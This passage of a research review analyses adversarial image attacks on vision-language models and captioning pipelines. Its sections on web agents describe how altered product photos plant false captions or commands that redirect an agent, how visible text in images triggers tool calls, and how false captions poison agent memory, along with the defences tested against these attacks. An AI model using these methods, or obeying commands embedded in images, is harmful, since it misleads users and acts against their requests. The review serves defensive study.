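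Other studies of trained-connector models found similar results. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) also forces long outputs, which stayed above 1,000 tokens at every temperature tested. In *TRAP* (2025), Kang, Yeon and Singh altered one of four pictures so that a model would prefer it, and their success rate hardly changed with temperature. However, they counted an attack as successful if the model chose the altered picture in more than 25 of 100 trials, and such a low threshold could hide an effect of randomness.

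Sampling can also help an attacker. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), attacks on models that generate moves instead of sentences succeeded more often with top-k and nucleus sampling than with greedy decoding. Unexpectedly, an attack adapted to top-k sampling did somewhat worse against top-k sampling than the original attack did. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) shows, using trained-connector models and 200 COCO photographs, that an attack can corrupt a model's internal representation of an image without changing the text. Sampling might expose such damage in captions, because it would sometimes output a false word that had risen to second place, which greedy decoding would never choose.

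The missing experiment would use Img2LLM or Plug-and-Play VQA on VQAv2 and OK-VQA, with the language model unchanged. Researchers would compute a separate attack on BLIP for each of the four main decoding strategies, with a budget of 8/255, then test every set of altered images with all four strategies. With greedy decoding and beam search, variety among the 100 captions would come only from the patches. Researchers would record accuracy, the share of false captions per image and how often the attacker's chosen answer appears, and compare the results with those for unaltered images and random noise. They could then switch off Img2LLM's selection steps one at a time.

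Comparing the attacks would settle the objection about gradients. If images prepared for greedy decoding fail against sampling but those prepared for sampling succeed, the randomness stops only attackers who haven't adapted to it. If both fail at the same budget, and still fail when the random choices are fixed, either the protection comes from something else in the pipeline or the attacks are too weak to be a useful test.

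## How far do attacks lower accuracy on visual question answering benchmarks?

Researchers usually report how much an attack lowers accuracy on VQAv2, OK-VQA or a similar benchmark. The size of the drop depends on how they score the answers and on how many answers the system could have guessed correctly without the image.

### From answers to a headline figure

In the standard scoring, ten people have answered each question, and an answer that $n$ of them gave earns

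$$\mathrm{acc}=\min\left(\frac{n}{3},\,1\right)$$

The official program averages this score over the ten ways of leaving one person out, which makes machine scores comparable with human ones, as VQA's *Results Format Overview* explains. Suppose three people answered "bar". Leaving out one of those three gives 2/3, and leaving out any of the other seven gives 1, so the average is 0.9. An answer earns 0.3 if it matches one person's, 0.6 if it matches two, and full credit if it matches four, according to *The Wisdom of MaSSeS* (2018). The program ignores capital letters and articles, so "A bar" and "bar" count as the same answer.

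Accuracy is the average score over all questions. Suppose a system answers five questions about the photograph of the man at the bar, once before an attacker alters it and once after.

| Question | Answer before | Score | Answer after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the man's job? | bartender | 1.0 | cook | 0 |
| What colour is his shirt? | red | 1.0 | red | 1.0 |
| Where is he? | bar | 0.9 | restaurant | 0.3 |
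| What is he doing? | serving | 0.6 | serving | 0.6 |
| What is in the glass? | wine | 0 | soup | 0 |

Accuracy falls from 70% to 38%, a drop of 32 percentage points, or 46% of the original score. The attack success rate depends on what counts as a success. In *VQAttack*, Yin, Ye and colleagues (2024) attacked models fine-tuned for VQA by altering both the image and the wording of the question, and aimed for any answer outside the set of correct ones. By that standard, "restaurant" is a failure for the attacker because one annotator gave it. The attack succeeds only on the question about the man's job, one of the four questions that the system first got at least partly right, so the rate is 25%. If every changed answer counts, the rate is 60%.

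The captioning attack in *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) succeeded against GPT-4o 81% of the time by a "soft" criterion and 74% by a "hard" one. In the same paper's visual question answering test, the attacker wanted one fixed answer, "None of above," so the success rate can't be compared with a loss of accuracy.

### The no-image floor

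A system that never sees the picture still gets some questions right. Its score is the no-image floor, and the useful measure of an attack is how much of the gain above that floor it removes:

$$\text{share removed}=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{attack}}}{A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{floor}}}$$

Img2LLM scored 59.5% on VQAv2 with its descriptions and 18.1% with only an instruction, so the descriptions added 41.4 points. An attack that lowered its accuracy to 30% would have roughly halved the score, but it would have removed 29.5 of those points, or 71%.

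Even the 71% may be too low, because the prompt behind the 18.1% contained no worked examples to show the language model what kind of answer to give. The question-answering model in Plug-and-Play VQA, which didn't need such examples, scored 33.4% without captions. With 33.4% as the floor, the same attack would have removed 113% of the gain, leaving the system less accurate than if it had ignored the image. The 113% is only an illustration, because the two floors come from different language models. A fair floor for Img2LLM would leave out the captions but keep worked examples, taken from other images.

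An attack can push accuracy below the level of guessing because a false description replaces guesses that would have been right. Suppose a system can guess the right answer to 33% of questions. An attacker plants a false scene that determines the system's answers to 80% of them, and only 10% of those answers are right. If the system guesses at the rest, its accuracy is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 33%, or about 15%. 0-Attack, which plants false scenes, left six commercial models at 16.1% accuracy.

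### When the attacker knows the question and the answer

The largest measured drops in accuracy come from white-box attacks on trained-connector models by an attacker who knows both the question and its correct answer. Schlarmann and Hein tested OpenFlamingo on 1,000 examples each from OK-VQA and VizWiz, a set of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs. For each example, they picked one of the annotators' answers and ran a 500-step attack to minimize the probability that the model would give it.

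| Benchmark | Unaltered | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OK-VQA | 34.7% | 1.9% | 1.1% |
| VizWiz | 17.9% | 3.1% | 2.1% |

Giving the model four worked examples with unaltered pictures didn't help. On OK-VQA its accuracy still fell from 32.9% to 1.9% at the smaller budget.

These scores are almost certainly far below what the language model would get without any description of the picture. PICa, which used a larger language model and worked examples, got 30.1% on OK-VQA with an empty description. The attack pushes the model away from the correct answer in particular, even one it could have guessed without the picture, so a score near zero doesn't show that the model has lost all information about the picture.

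Malik and colleagues attacked LLaVA-1.5-7B on 500 VQAv2 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and found that the drop in accuracy depended heavily on the attacker's effort. An attack against one correct answer lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 26.3%. A stronger attack, which worked against several correct answers and then retried the questions the model still answered correctly at higher numerical precision, lowered it to zero. On OK-VQA, accuracy fell from 56.3% to 8.1% under the simpler attack and to zero under the stronger one. The scoring rule probably explains part of this difference. If an attack stops the model from answering "bar", the model may answer "pub" instead, which earns credit if enough annotators wrote it. Some of the accuracy that remains after a simple attack is therefore due to the weakness of the attack and doesn't show that the model is robust.

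The same caution applies to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*. It compares LLaVA-1.5-13B with Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, which has a trained connector, on 500 VQAv2 questions.

| Budget | LLaVA-1.5-13B | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 4/255 | 80.6% | 32.4% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The paper concludes that Llama appears more robust, particularly against large perturbations, because it lost fewer points. At 16/255 it lost 6.6 points and LLaVA lost 10.6. But Llama started from a much lower score, so it lost a larger share of its accuracy, 15% against LLaVA's 12%. Meta reports 75.2% for the same model on VQAv2, and the paper attributes its own lower figure mainly to set-up details such as the prompt format. If Llama could have scored 33% by guessing, the attack at 4/255 removed all the accuracy that the image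 contributed.

LLaVA's scores look too high for different reasons. The model still got half the questions right at a budget of 255/255, which lets the attacker replace the whole picture. The attack took only 5 to 30 steps, while Malik and colleagues used 100. The scoring was also lenient, since an answer counted as correct if it contained an annotator's answer or was contained in one. Taken literally, this rule would accept "no" where an annotator had written "snow". I would not rank the two models on these results.

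### When the attacker knows neither

Three studies of trained-connector models cover attackers who don't know what people will ask about the picture.

Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, attacked only the image encoders of LLaVA-1.5-13B, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, a version of BLIP-2 trained to follow instructions. For VQAv2, they altered each picture so that it matched the text "a photo of a" followed by the name of its main object less closely. With a budget of 8/255, PGD lowered LLaVA's accuracy from 78.4% to 64.4%, BLIP-2's from 66.9% to 50.6% and InstructBLIP's from 76.1% to 56.3%. At a budget of 51/255, where the noise is obvious, the three models still scored between 42% and 51%. People who see only the questions score 40.8%, so the models' accuracy may have had little room to fall further.

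In *QAVA*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured how much knowing the question helps an attacker. They took 32 images with 50 questions each and attacked InstructBLIP with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows the model's accuracy over all 50 questions.

| Questions used to compute the attack | Part of the model attacked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | None | 78.0% |
| One of the 50 | Whole model | 57.1% |
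| All 50 | Whole model | 42.4% |
| 25 random questions about other images | Whole model | 54.5% |
| 10 random questions about other images | Connector's output | 44.9% |

The last row is QAVA. The output of InstructBLIP's connector, the Q-Former, depends on both the image and the question. QAVA records this output for the original image with each random question, then alters the image to push the outputs as far from the recorded ones as possible. It did almost as well as an attack that knew every question, and took 5% of the time. Using a single random question was nearly as effective, at 45.7%. On OK-VQA, QAVA lowered accuracy from 56.9% to 23.9%.

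Zhang and colleagues say they can't yet explain why irrelevant questions work so well. The Q-Former may extract much the same information whatever the question, in which case corrupting that information for one question would corrupt it for most. But the attack depends on the model. Images prepared using versions of InstructBLIP lowered the accuracy of LLaVA, which has a different encoder, only from 78.3% to between 64% and 69%.

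*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that requires neither a question nor the name of an object. It changes the encoder's features for each image patch so that they point as far as possible from their original direction. With a budget of 4/255, the attack lowered caption scores by a relative 94.5%, averaged over OpenFlamingo and two sizes of LLaVA. On TextVQA, a benchmark about writing that appears in pictures, average accuracy fell from 33.3% to 8.1%, a relative loss of 75.7%. On VQAv2 it fell from 66.2% to 36.3%, a relative loss of 45.2%.

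Differences in how accurately a model can guess without the image could explain much of the difference between the two benchmarks, since the name on a shop sign is harder to guess than the colour of a wall. On VQAv2, the attack lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy from 74.5% to 38.4%. If LLaVA could have scored 33.4% without the image, as the model in Plug-and-Play VQA did, the attack removed 88% of the accuracy the image added.

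All three attacks hurt captions more than answers.

| Attack | Model | Caption score, before and after | VQAv2 accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 36.6 → 13.1 | 78.4% → 64.4% |
| Cui and colleagues | BLIP-2 | 32.3 → 1.4 | 66.9% → 50.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | InstructBLIP-7B | 160.5 → 16.9 | 78.0% → 44.9% |
| Mei and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 115.5 → 7.1 | 74.5% → 38.4% |

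(Cui and colleagues' caption score is the percentage of captions that led back to the right image in a search. The others measure agreement with human captions and can exceed 100.)

Cui and colleagues prepared different altered images for the two tasks, which may exaggerate the contrast between the tasks in their results. Mei and colleagues suggest that a model pays less attention to the image when answering a question than when captioning. They measured an average attention weight on the image of 0.08 during question answering and 0.10 during captioning, and a weight on the user's instruction of 0.47 during question answering and 0.35 during captioning. The difference for the image is small, and guessing seems at least as good an explanation for the contrast, because a model can guess that a wall is white but can't guess a whole caption.

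### Which questions survive

Cui and colleagues found that the loss of accuracy depended on what the question was about. LLaVA's accuracy fell most on questions that began with phrases such as "what animal" or "what color", and least on those that began with "is", "has" or "can". Given one altered picture of a plane, the model got the plane's colour wrong but correctly answered whether the photograph was taken at sunset. Cui and colleagues conclude that an attack aimed at the main object has little effect on answers about the rest of the picture.

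Guessing may also explain why attacks lower accuracy less on yes-or-no questions, since a coin toss gets about half of them right. In the QAVA results, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 73.8% on yes-or-no questions, and from 67.0% to 22.1% on questions that needed neither a yes or no nor a number. If guessing gets 50% of yes-or-no questions right, the attack removed roughly 46% of the accuracy that came from the image. For the other questions the share is at least 67%, the figure if guessing never gives a right answer. Guessing therefore explains some of the difference between the two types of question, but not all of it.

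That still doesn't prove that information about the background survives the attack, since yes-or-no questions may need less detail. A better test would ask the same kind of question about the main object and the background, such as the colour of the plane and the colour of a truck parked beside it.

Attacks lower accuracy only slightly when the question supplies most of the information needed to answer it. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions that often come with explanatory text, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 71.6% to 68.8% under the attack that lowered its VQAv2 score by 14 points.

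### What a caption pipeline would probably lose

Two non-exhaustive literature searches found no study that reports a caption pipeline's benchmark accuracy before and after an attack. The direct evidence on Img2LLM consists of similarity scores and success rates from the transfer and query attacks, all for a question about the image's contents. Estimates of lost accuracy therefore have to come from the trained-connector models.

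The near-zero accuracies are the least likely to carry over to systems that give the language model a caption instead of the image. The attacks that produce them need a gradient from the correct answer back to the pixels, which the caption interrupts. An attacker can target the captioner instead, but this requires a new false caption for each question and gives less control over the final answer.

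The attacks on encoders should carry over much better to caption pipelines, because a captioner also has an image encoder and these attacks do the most damage to captions. In a trained-connector model, the language model may still receive usable features from the background of an attacked picture, while in a caption pipeline it learns about the background only if a caption mentions it.

Another experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests that a model readily follows text when the image is unreliable. Adding a one-sentence description of the correct object to the prompt raised BLIP-2's accuracy at naming the main object in attacked pictures from 28.6% to 87.5%. Under a much stronger attack, accuracy with the description reached 98.4%, slightly above the score on unaltered pictures, and they suspect that the model was repeating the description without using the image. A false description would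 presumably have caused wrong answers just as easily. In a caption pipeline, the language model receives only text, so it has no image to check the caption against.

QAVA's main finding should also hold for a pipeline that captions a picture once and answers many questions from that caption, because the attacker has even less need to know the questions. Zhang and colleagues computed their altered images without any captioning task, yet the images still ruined InstructBLIP's captions.

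An attack that only erases true content should therefore lower a caption pipeline's accuracy towards what it would be without the image. Img2LLM would probably score in the thirties or somewhat higher on VQAv2, since the worked examples would still show the language model what kind of answer to give. An attack that plants a false scene could lower the score further. Erasing content should lower accuracy by less on OK-VQA, where PICa lost only 18 points when it had no description of the image.

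### Generic and question-specific captions

Without an attack, question-specific captions like Img2LLM's give only slightly higher accuracy than generic captions, which describe the whole picture. Before any filtering, Guo and colleagues got 58.1% on VQAv2 with question-specific captions and 57.1% with generic ones. The gain was small even though the right answer appeared more often in the examples made from question-specific captions, with a hit rate of 0.821 against 0.725.

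No published test repeats the comparison between generic and specific captions under attack, and the result would depend on what the test measured. Suppose 60 of 100 questions are about the main object and 40 are about the background. Both kinds of caption contain the answers to 50 of the object questions, but generic captions contain the answers to only 10 of the background questions, while specific captions contain 25. The language model guesses correctly on a third of the remaining questions. An attack then removes the main object from every caption and leaves the background description unchanged.

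| Captions | Correct before | Correct after | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 73 | 40 | 33 |
| Question-specific | 83 | 50 | 33 |

The system that uses generic captions fails on 60 questions, compared with 50 for the other system, but the attack reduces the number of correct answers by the same amount in both. Reporting only the drop in accuracy would therefore hide the difference between them.

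If the attack also moved the relevance map, as Zhao and colleagues saw in a few pictures, the captioner would describe the wrong patches and question-specific captions would lose their advantage. Researchers could test this by giving both kinds of captioner the same altered images and scoring questions about the attacked object separately from the rest. If the background survives the attack, question-specific captions should do better only on the questions that aren't about the attacked object.

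## What happens when an agent acts on the description?

A web agent carries out tasks on websites, such as ordering the cheapest red blanket in a shop. At each step, a language model reads a representation of the page and picks an action, such as clicking a button or typing in a field. If the model relies on a captioner to describe the pictures, a false caption can make the agent give a wrong answer, buy the wrong item or post an unwanted comment.

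### Why web agents use captions

In *VisualWebArena*, Koh, Lo and colleagues (2024) tested early agents on 910 tasks in copies of a classified-ads site, a shop and a forum. Their text-only agents read the accessibility tree, an outline of a page's text, links and buttons meant for tools such as screen readers. Every task required some understanding of a picture, but this outline contains little information about pictures, so the researchers ran the captioner BLIP-2 on each picture and inserted the captions into the outline. GPT-4 then chose actions from text alone, which made this agent a caption pipeline.

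| Language model | What it received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Page outline | 7.25% |
| GPT-4 | Page outline and captions | 12.75% |
| GPT-4V | Page outline, captions and screenshot | 15.05% |
| GPT-4V | Captions and a screenshot with numbered elements | 16.37% |
| None (people) | The page itself | 88.70% |

Captions added 5.5 points and the screenshot added only 2.3 more, though part of that second gain may come from the change of model. Weaker language models gained less from captions, and LLaMA-2-70B did slightly worse with them (0.7%, compared with 1.1% without them).

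Today's agents are far better than these, but *CaptionQA* (2025) notes that search, recommendation and agent pipelines still often give a language model captions, alt text or extracted text instead of the image.

### One altered picture

In *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Agents* (2024), Wu, Koh and colleagues attacked agents that received both captions and a screenshot. This paper is the first version of *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, whose overall results appear earlier in this report. Their attacker might be a seller who can change the photograph of one product but nothing else on the site. The seller doesn't know where the product will appear or which number its button will have, so the attack can't aim for a particular click.

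The attacker's goal can be illusioning or goal misdirection. In illusioning, the agent still tries to do what the user asked but is wrong about what is on the page. For example, a user wants the planter with the most plants, and the agent believes the seller's planter holds five when it holds one. In goal misdirection, the agent does something the user never requested, such as upvoting a post.

The researchers wrote 200 such tasks, based on VisualWebArena tasks that their best agent could complete without an attack. Each task began on the page with the altered picture, and 70% of these pages had more than ten pictures. The perturbation budget was 16/256.

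For agents with an external captioner, the attack used the weights of that captioner, LLaVA, to make it write a chosen caption. Some captions were ordinary false descriptions, such as "a blue dirt bike parked in the grass". Others contained claims that no photograph could support, such as that the item was the cheapest on the page or that the seller had a different name. For misdirection, the captions were commands that opened with phrases such as "THIS IS VERY, VERY IMPORTANT!!!!!", unlike anything a captioner normally writes.

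For agents without this captioner, they attacked four CLIP models at once and relied on transfer. If $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the image and text encoders of model $i$, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{i=1}^{4}\Big[\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,g_i(c^+)\big)-\cos\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,g_i(c^-)\big)\Big]$$

where $c^+$ is the false description, such as "a white cellphone", and $c^-$ the true one, "a black cellphone". The attack was not pure transfer, because the researchers also had vision-language models describe several versions of each image and kept the version whose description came closest to the false one. Both the true description and the use of several encoders mattered. When the target concerned something visible, such as an object or a colour, GPT-4V described 71% of the altered images as intended. Without $c^-$ this fell to 46%, and with a single CLIP model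 it was between 9% and 31%.

The table gives the share of tasks on which the agent achieved the attacker's goal. The columns for an external captioner come from the attack on LLaVA, and the other two come from the attack on CLIP.

| Language model | External captioner, misdirection | External captioner, illusioning | Own captions, illusioning | No captions, illusioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 57% | 75% | 43% | 21% |
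| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 28% | 56% | 32% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 45% | 58% | 26% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 11% | 48% | 34% | 18% |

In the final version of the study, the overall rates with an external captioner were 67% for GPT-4V and 31% for GPT-4o, close to the averages of the rates for the two kinds of goal here. When GPT-4o used its own captions, the overall rate was 19%.

The attack success rates are more striking when compared with the agents' ordinary performance, because an agent has to be competent to carry out an attacker's goal. Without an attack, GPT-4V with the captioner completed 82% of the users' tasks, Gemini 62% and Claude 61%, and illusioning succeeded almost as often.

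Removing the external captioner is the simplest defence, but it lowered GPT-4V's success rate on the users' tasks from 82% to 60%. GPT-4o gained little from the captioner on these tasks. Without it, the model's success rate fell only from 74% to 73%, while the success rate of illusioning attacks fell from 48% to 18%.

Having the language model write its own captions kept most of the benefit, and the images made for LLaVA worked only 5–6% of the time. But the attack on CLIP worked better against these agents than against agents with no captions, probably because a model writing a caption receives the altered picture by itself, while in a screenshot the picture is small and surrounded by other content. Wu and colleagues tested this with a simplified page of four pictures. Making the pictures larger relative to the page raised the attack's success rate from 29% to 55%, or from 13% to 38% when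 the page also contained text about the original picture.

The attacker doesn't need to know the user's request in advance. When an attack on the external captioner worked once, the same altered picture also worked with a different user goal in 67–87% of cases, depending on the language model.

### Why an agent may trust the caption over the picture

GPT-4V described 95% of the altered pictures accurately when it was shown them by themselves, and it never produced the attacker's caption. When it ran as an agent, however, it usually acted on that caption. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models are strongly biased towards text when it conflicts with an image.

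Other researchers have found the same tendency, but not in every model. *Words or Vision* (2025) reports a "blind faith in text" among ten vision-language models. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired pictures with contradictory captions, such as a picture of a dog with "A photo of a cat". Some models favoured the caption and others the image.

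Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, offer an explanation that covers both results. They gave four small open models a picture and a passage that supported different answers, then degraded each source by blurring the picture or replacing words in the passage. A simple formula predicted which answer a model would prefer:

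$$s=\beta_T e_T+\beta_V e_V+\pi_0$$

Here $s$ is the log-odds of the passage's answer against the picture's, so positive values favour the passage. The terms $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the strength of the evidence from the text and the image, $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights the model gives them, and $\pi_0$ is the model's preference before it receives either. The researchers tested the formula on combinations of damage they had not used to fit it, and it accounted for 80–86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's.

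Suppose a caption calls a red motorcycle blue. Measured as log-odds for "blue", the text evidence is 4 and the image evidence is −2, and the model has no prior preference. Even if the model weights the image by 1.2 and the text by only 0.8, the total is 3.2 − 2.4 = 0.8, which gives "blue" a probability of 69%. Blurring the picture enough to halve its evidence raises the total to 2.0 and the probability to 88%. A model can therefore follow the text without any bias towards text, because the text is clearer.

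This explanation fits the web agents well. A caption states the colour, while the picture may be a thumbnail among twenty others. GPT-4V described the pictures accurately when they were shown alone, which doesn't prove that it could see the same details in the screenshot. Captions are also usually right, and GPT-4V took the correct step 89% of the time with them, against 65% without, so relying on them is sensible unless someone attacks the captioner. However, Barua and colleagues used blurred pictures and whole passages rather than adversarial images and short captions, so the explanation remains a plausible extension of their result.

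### False descriptions and instructions

A false caption such as "a blue dirt bike" misleads an agent that is still trying to serve the user, while a caption that orders the agent to upvote a post works only if the agent obeys someone other than the user. Developers can train a model to give commands in captions and web pages less authority than the user's, but this training doesn't help the model judge whether a caption is true.

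The attack on GPT-4o's captioner succeeded on 48% of illusioning tasks but only 11% of misdirection tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's training on which instructions take priority may explain the lower figure. The two kinds of task can overlap, since some of the illusioning captions also told the agent to ignore the price on the page.

An instruction in a caption may also have little effect if the agent can't carry it out. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, repeated the captioner attack on VisualWebArena agents with BLIP-2 captions and counted only cases where the browser clicked the attacker's item. The attack succeeded 8.9% or 9.3% of the time, depending on how the agent represented the page. It is unclear how much of this low rate comes from captions that stayed correct despite the attack and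 how much from the agents' language model, CogVLM, which had completed only 0.33% of tasks in the original VisualWebArena tests. An attack that optimized the image to cause the click directly succeeded about 96% of the time, but it needed the weights of a model that could see the page.

An attacker can also write the instruction on the picture in ordinary visible letters. Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, did this with document images that users had asked unrelated questions about. The instruction was meant to make the model call a particular software tool with exact arguments. An automated search revised the wording, using up to 1,600 queries per image. Without defences, the attack succeeded on 47% of images with each of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and on 85% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three models received the image directly.

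Chen and colleagues then tried the same images with several defences.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Prompt to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Prompt to use tools only at the user's request | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution and restoring the size | 4% | 25% | 57% |
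| Extracted text, with suspected instructions removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| All extracted text, marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

In the last three rows, another model extracted the writing from the image, and the main model received this text alongside the image. The most consistent reduction came from supplying all of the text, including the attacker's instruction, between two reminders not to follow it. The reminders may account for most of this reduction, because the researchers did not test extracted text without reminders or a filter. They also kept the image in the input in every test, so they did not test a model that reads only the extracted text. They did not adapt the attack to each defence, and an attacker who did would probably succeed more often.

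Hidden perturbations were much worse at triggering tool calls. Chen and colleagues reran Wu and colleagues' CLIP attack with no limit on the size of the change, and it never produced the required tool call on any of six recent models. But 0-Attack made recent commercial models describe a false scene for most images. A false description is an easier target because many wordings would count as success, whereas a tool call fails if one argument is wrong. An attacker without the model's weights can therefore more realistically use a hidden perturbation to plant a false description than an instruction.

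### When the language model receives only text

All the agents that Wu and colleagues attacked received images of the page. A text-only agent like GPT-4 with BLIP-2 captions has no image to check the caption against, so only the model's prior expectations remain in the formula above. Wu and colleagues also tested a safety prompt that instructed agents to rely on the image if it disagreed with the text, but this cannot help a model that receives no image. Other text on the page could still expose a false caption. For example, the product title "black cellphone" contradicts a caption that describes a white one. But a user who asks about a single photograph may supply no such text.

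Illusioning would therefore probably succeed more often against a text-only agent than against the same language model with a screenshot. GPT-4o usually resisted misdirection, apparently because of how it treats instructions, so removing the screenshot might have less effect on how it responds to commands.

Turning an image into text may make an instruction in the image more dangerous. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) gave six vision-language models two conflicting harmless instructions, one typed and one written in an image. The models followed the typed instruction 2 to 300 times as often as the one in the image. The researchers also hid malicious instructions in documents and supplied each document as either text or a picture of the text. With a fixed set of attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro made the attacker's tool call in 98.2% of cases with text and 55.4% with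 pictures. The rates for Opus 4.7 were 5.4% and zero, and GPT-5.5 resisted the attacks in both formats.

A captioner that copies writing from a picture does the reverse of this defence, because it turns the instruction into text, which models follow more readily. The danger depends on the language model, as the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.5 shows, and on whether the captioner copies the words. It might instead report that the page contains a suspicious command, or leave the writing out. Repeat-After-Me made Qwen3-VL-32B produce the attacker's tool call on every image, so an attacker could perhaps use a similar method to make a captioner of this kind write a chosen caption, true or false, without access to its weights.

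If the agent saves a false description, it can also outlast the picture. Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque (2026), in *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?*, altered pictures users shared with agents that have long-term memory. A model captioned each picture, and the memory system stored the caption. When GPT-4o later answered questions using retrieved memories, its answers contained the planted claim 37.5% to 81.3% of the time, depending on the memory system. These rates are all multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each was measured on only 16 questions. The agents also retrieved the altered picture itself, so the stored caption was not their only source of the false claim.

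None of these experiments altered an image and then gave the language model only its caption. Researchers could test this directly with VisualWebArena's text-only agent by attacking BLIP-2, running the same language model with and without the screenshot, and counting false captions separately from completed actions. They would also need to score false descriptions separately from instructions, since a false description can lead a language model to buy the wrong motorcycle even if it ignores every command in the caption.

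## Can the image side be protected while the language model stays frozen?

A text-only language model can't check a caption against the picture, so a defender who keeps the model frozen has to stop the attack before the captioner writes anything false. The defender can clean every image first to try to destroy the perturbation, or harden the captioner's image encoder so that small changes to the pixels no longer change its features much. Researchers have tested both defenses mainly on trained-connector models.

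### Cleaning the image

A perturbation depends on fairly exact pixel values, which a defender can disturb without changing what the picture shows. JPEG compression, for example, splits an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, and rounds the strength of every pattern, the fine ones most heavily. If it rounds a strength to the nearest multiple of 10, and an attacker raises that strength from 13 to 14, both values become 10 and the change disappears. If the attacker raises it to 16 instead, it becomes 20, and compression has made the change larger.

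In *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried five cleaning defences against an attack that alters only the image but changes the task a model carries out. When a user asks whether any cutlery is visible, the altered image makes the model answer as if asked which animal is in the picture. The attacker alters the image, within a perturbation budget of 16/255, to push the model's internal state halfway through its layers towards the state that a picture of a sheep and the animal question would produce. The attacker also optimizes the image over resized, rotated, brightened, blurred and noisy versions of itself, which partly prepares the attack for cleaning.

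The table gives attack success rates averaged over five trained-connector models. One is the version of MiniGPT-4 that the attackers used to compute the images, and the other four include BLIP-2.

| Defence | What it does | COCO | ImageNet | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94% | 90% | 74% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size slightly, adds a black border and scales it back | 16% | 30% | 26% |
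| Random rotation | Turns the image by up to 15 degrees | 17% | 29% | 24% |
| JPEG compression | Compresses at quality 75 | 9% | 18% | 18% |
| SmoothVLM | Blacks out a random 20% of pixels in each of five copies and takes the majority answer | 1% | 2% | 6% |
| DPS | Answers from three partial crops, then uses those answers as hints for the full image | 29% | 39% | 25% |

Resizing and rotation each stopped most of the attacks, although Yang and colleagues describe their protection as limited. JPEG compression stopped even more, even though the attack penalizes fine-grained noise. Partial crops gave the least consistent protection. With DPS, the attack on COCO images never succeeded on BLIP-2 but succeeded 53% of the time on the model used to compute it.

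These figures probably overstate how well the defences work. An attack counts as successful only if the model carries out the attacker's task, so a defence that made the picture unreadable would score very well. The study doesn't report how often the defended models gave the right answer, or how much the defences hurt performance on unaltered images. Blacking out a fifth of the pixels could easily make small text unreadable. The attack also wasn't optimized against JPEG compression or random masking, and an attacker who expected these defences could optimize for average success across many compressed or masked versions of the image. Most of the rates are multiples of one in 102 or 103, which suggests about a hundred images per test, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

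A caption pipeline could compress, resize or rotate an image before captioning it and change nothing else. SmoothVLM is more awkward, because five captions rarely agree word for word. The pipeline would have to run five times and vote on the final answers. DPS needs a captioner that can take hints from a prompt, which suits a model like Qwen2.5-VL better than BLIP. (Qwen2.5-VL also resisted this attack better without any defence, with success rates of 13% to 29%.)

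In the one relevant result on a caption pipeline itself, DiffPure gave Img2LLM protection against AdvDiffVLM. That attack didn't adapt to the defence either.

### Adding noise

Malik and colleagues tested an even simpler defence on LLaVA, adding random noise to each image before the model processed it. Under their strongest attack, LLaVA with its standard CLIP encoder scored close to zero on captioning and question answering. Noise raised the scores to about the level of models with hardened encoders, and reduced performance on unaltered images only slightly. Warnings in the prompt helped only marginally in the same tests.

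They also examined why noise helps. Without it, the features of an attacked image had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to those of the original, where 1 means that the two point in the same direction. With enough noise, the similarity rose to 0.71. The same noise changed the features of unaltered images much less. An attacked image seems to sit at an unstable point in the encoder's feature space, and random noise tends to move it part of the way back toward the original.

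The defence still worked when the attacker averaged over many noisy versions of the image. But Malik and colleagues warn that it fails against an attacker who has full access and adapts to it completely, and they recommend it only where the attacker doesn't know how the defender processes images. It is therefore more useful against someone who uploads one altered photograph to many sites than against someone who studies a particular system.

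### Hardening the encoder without retraining the rest

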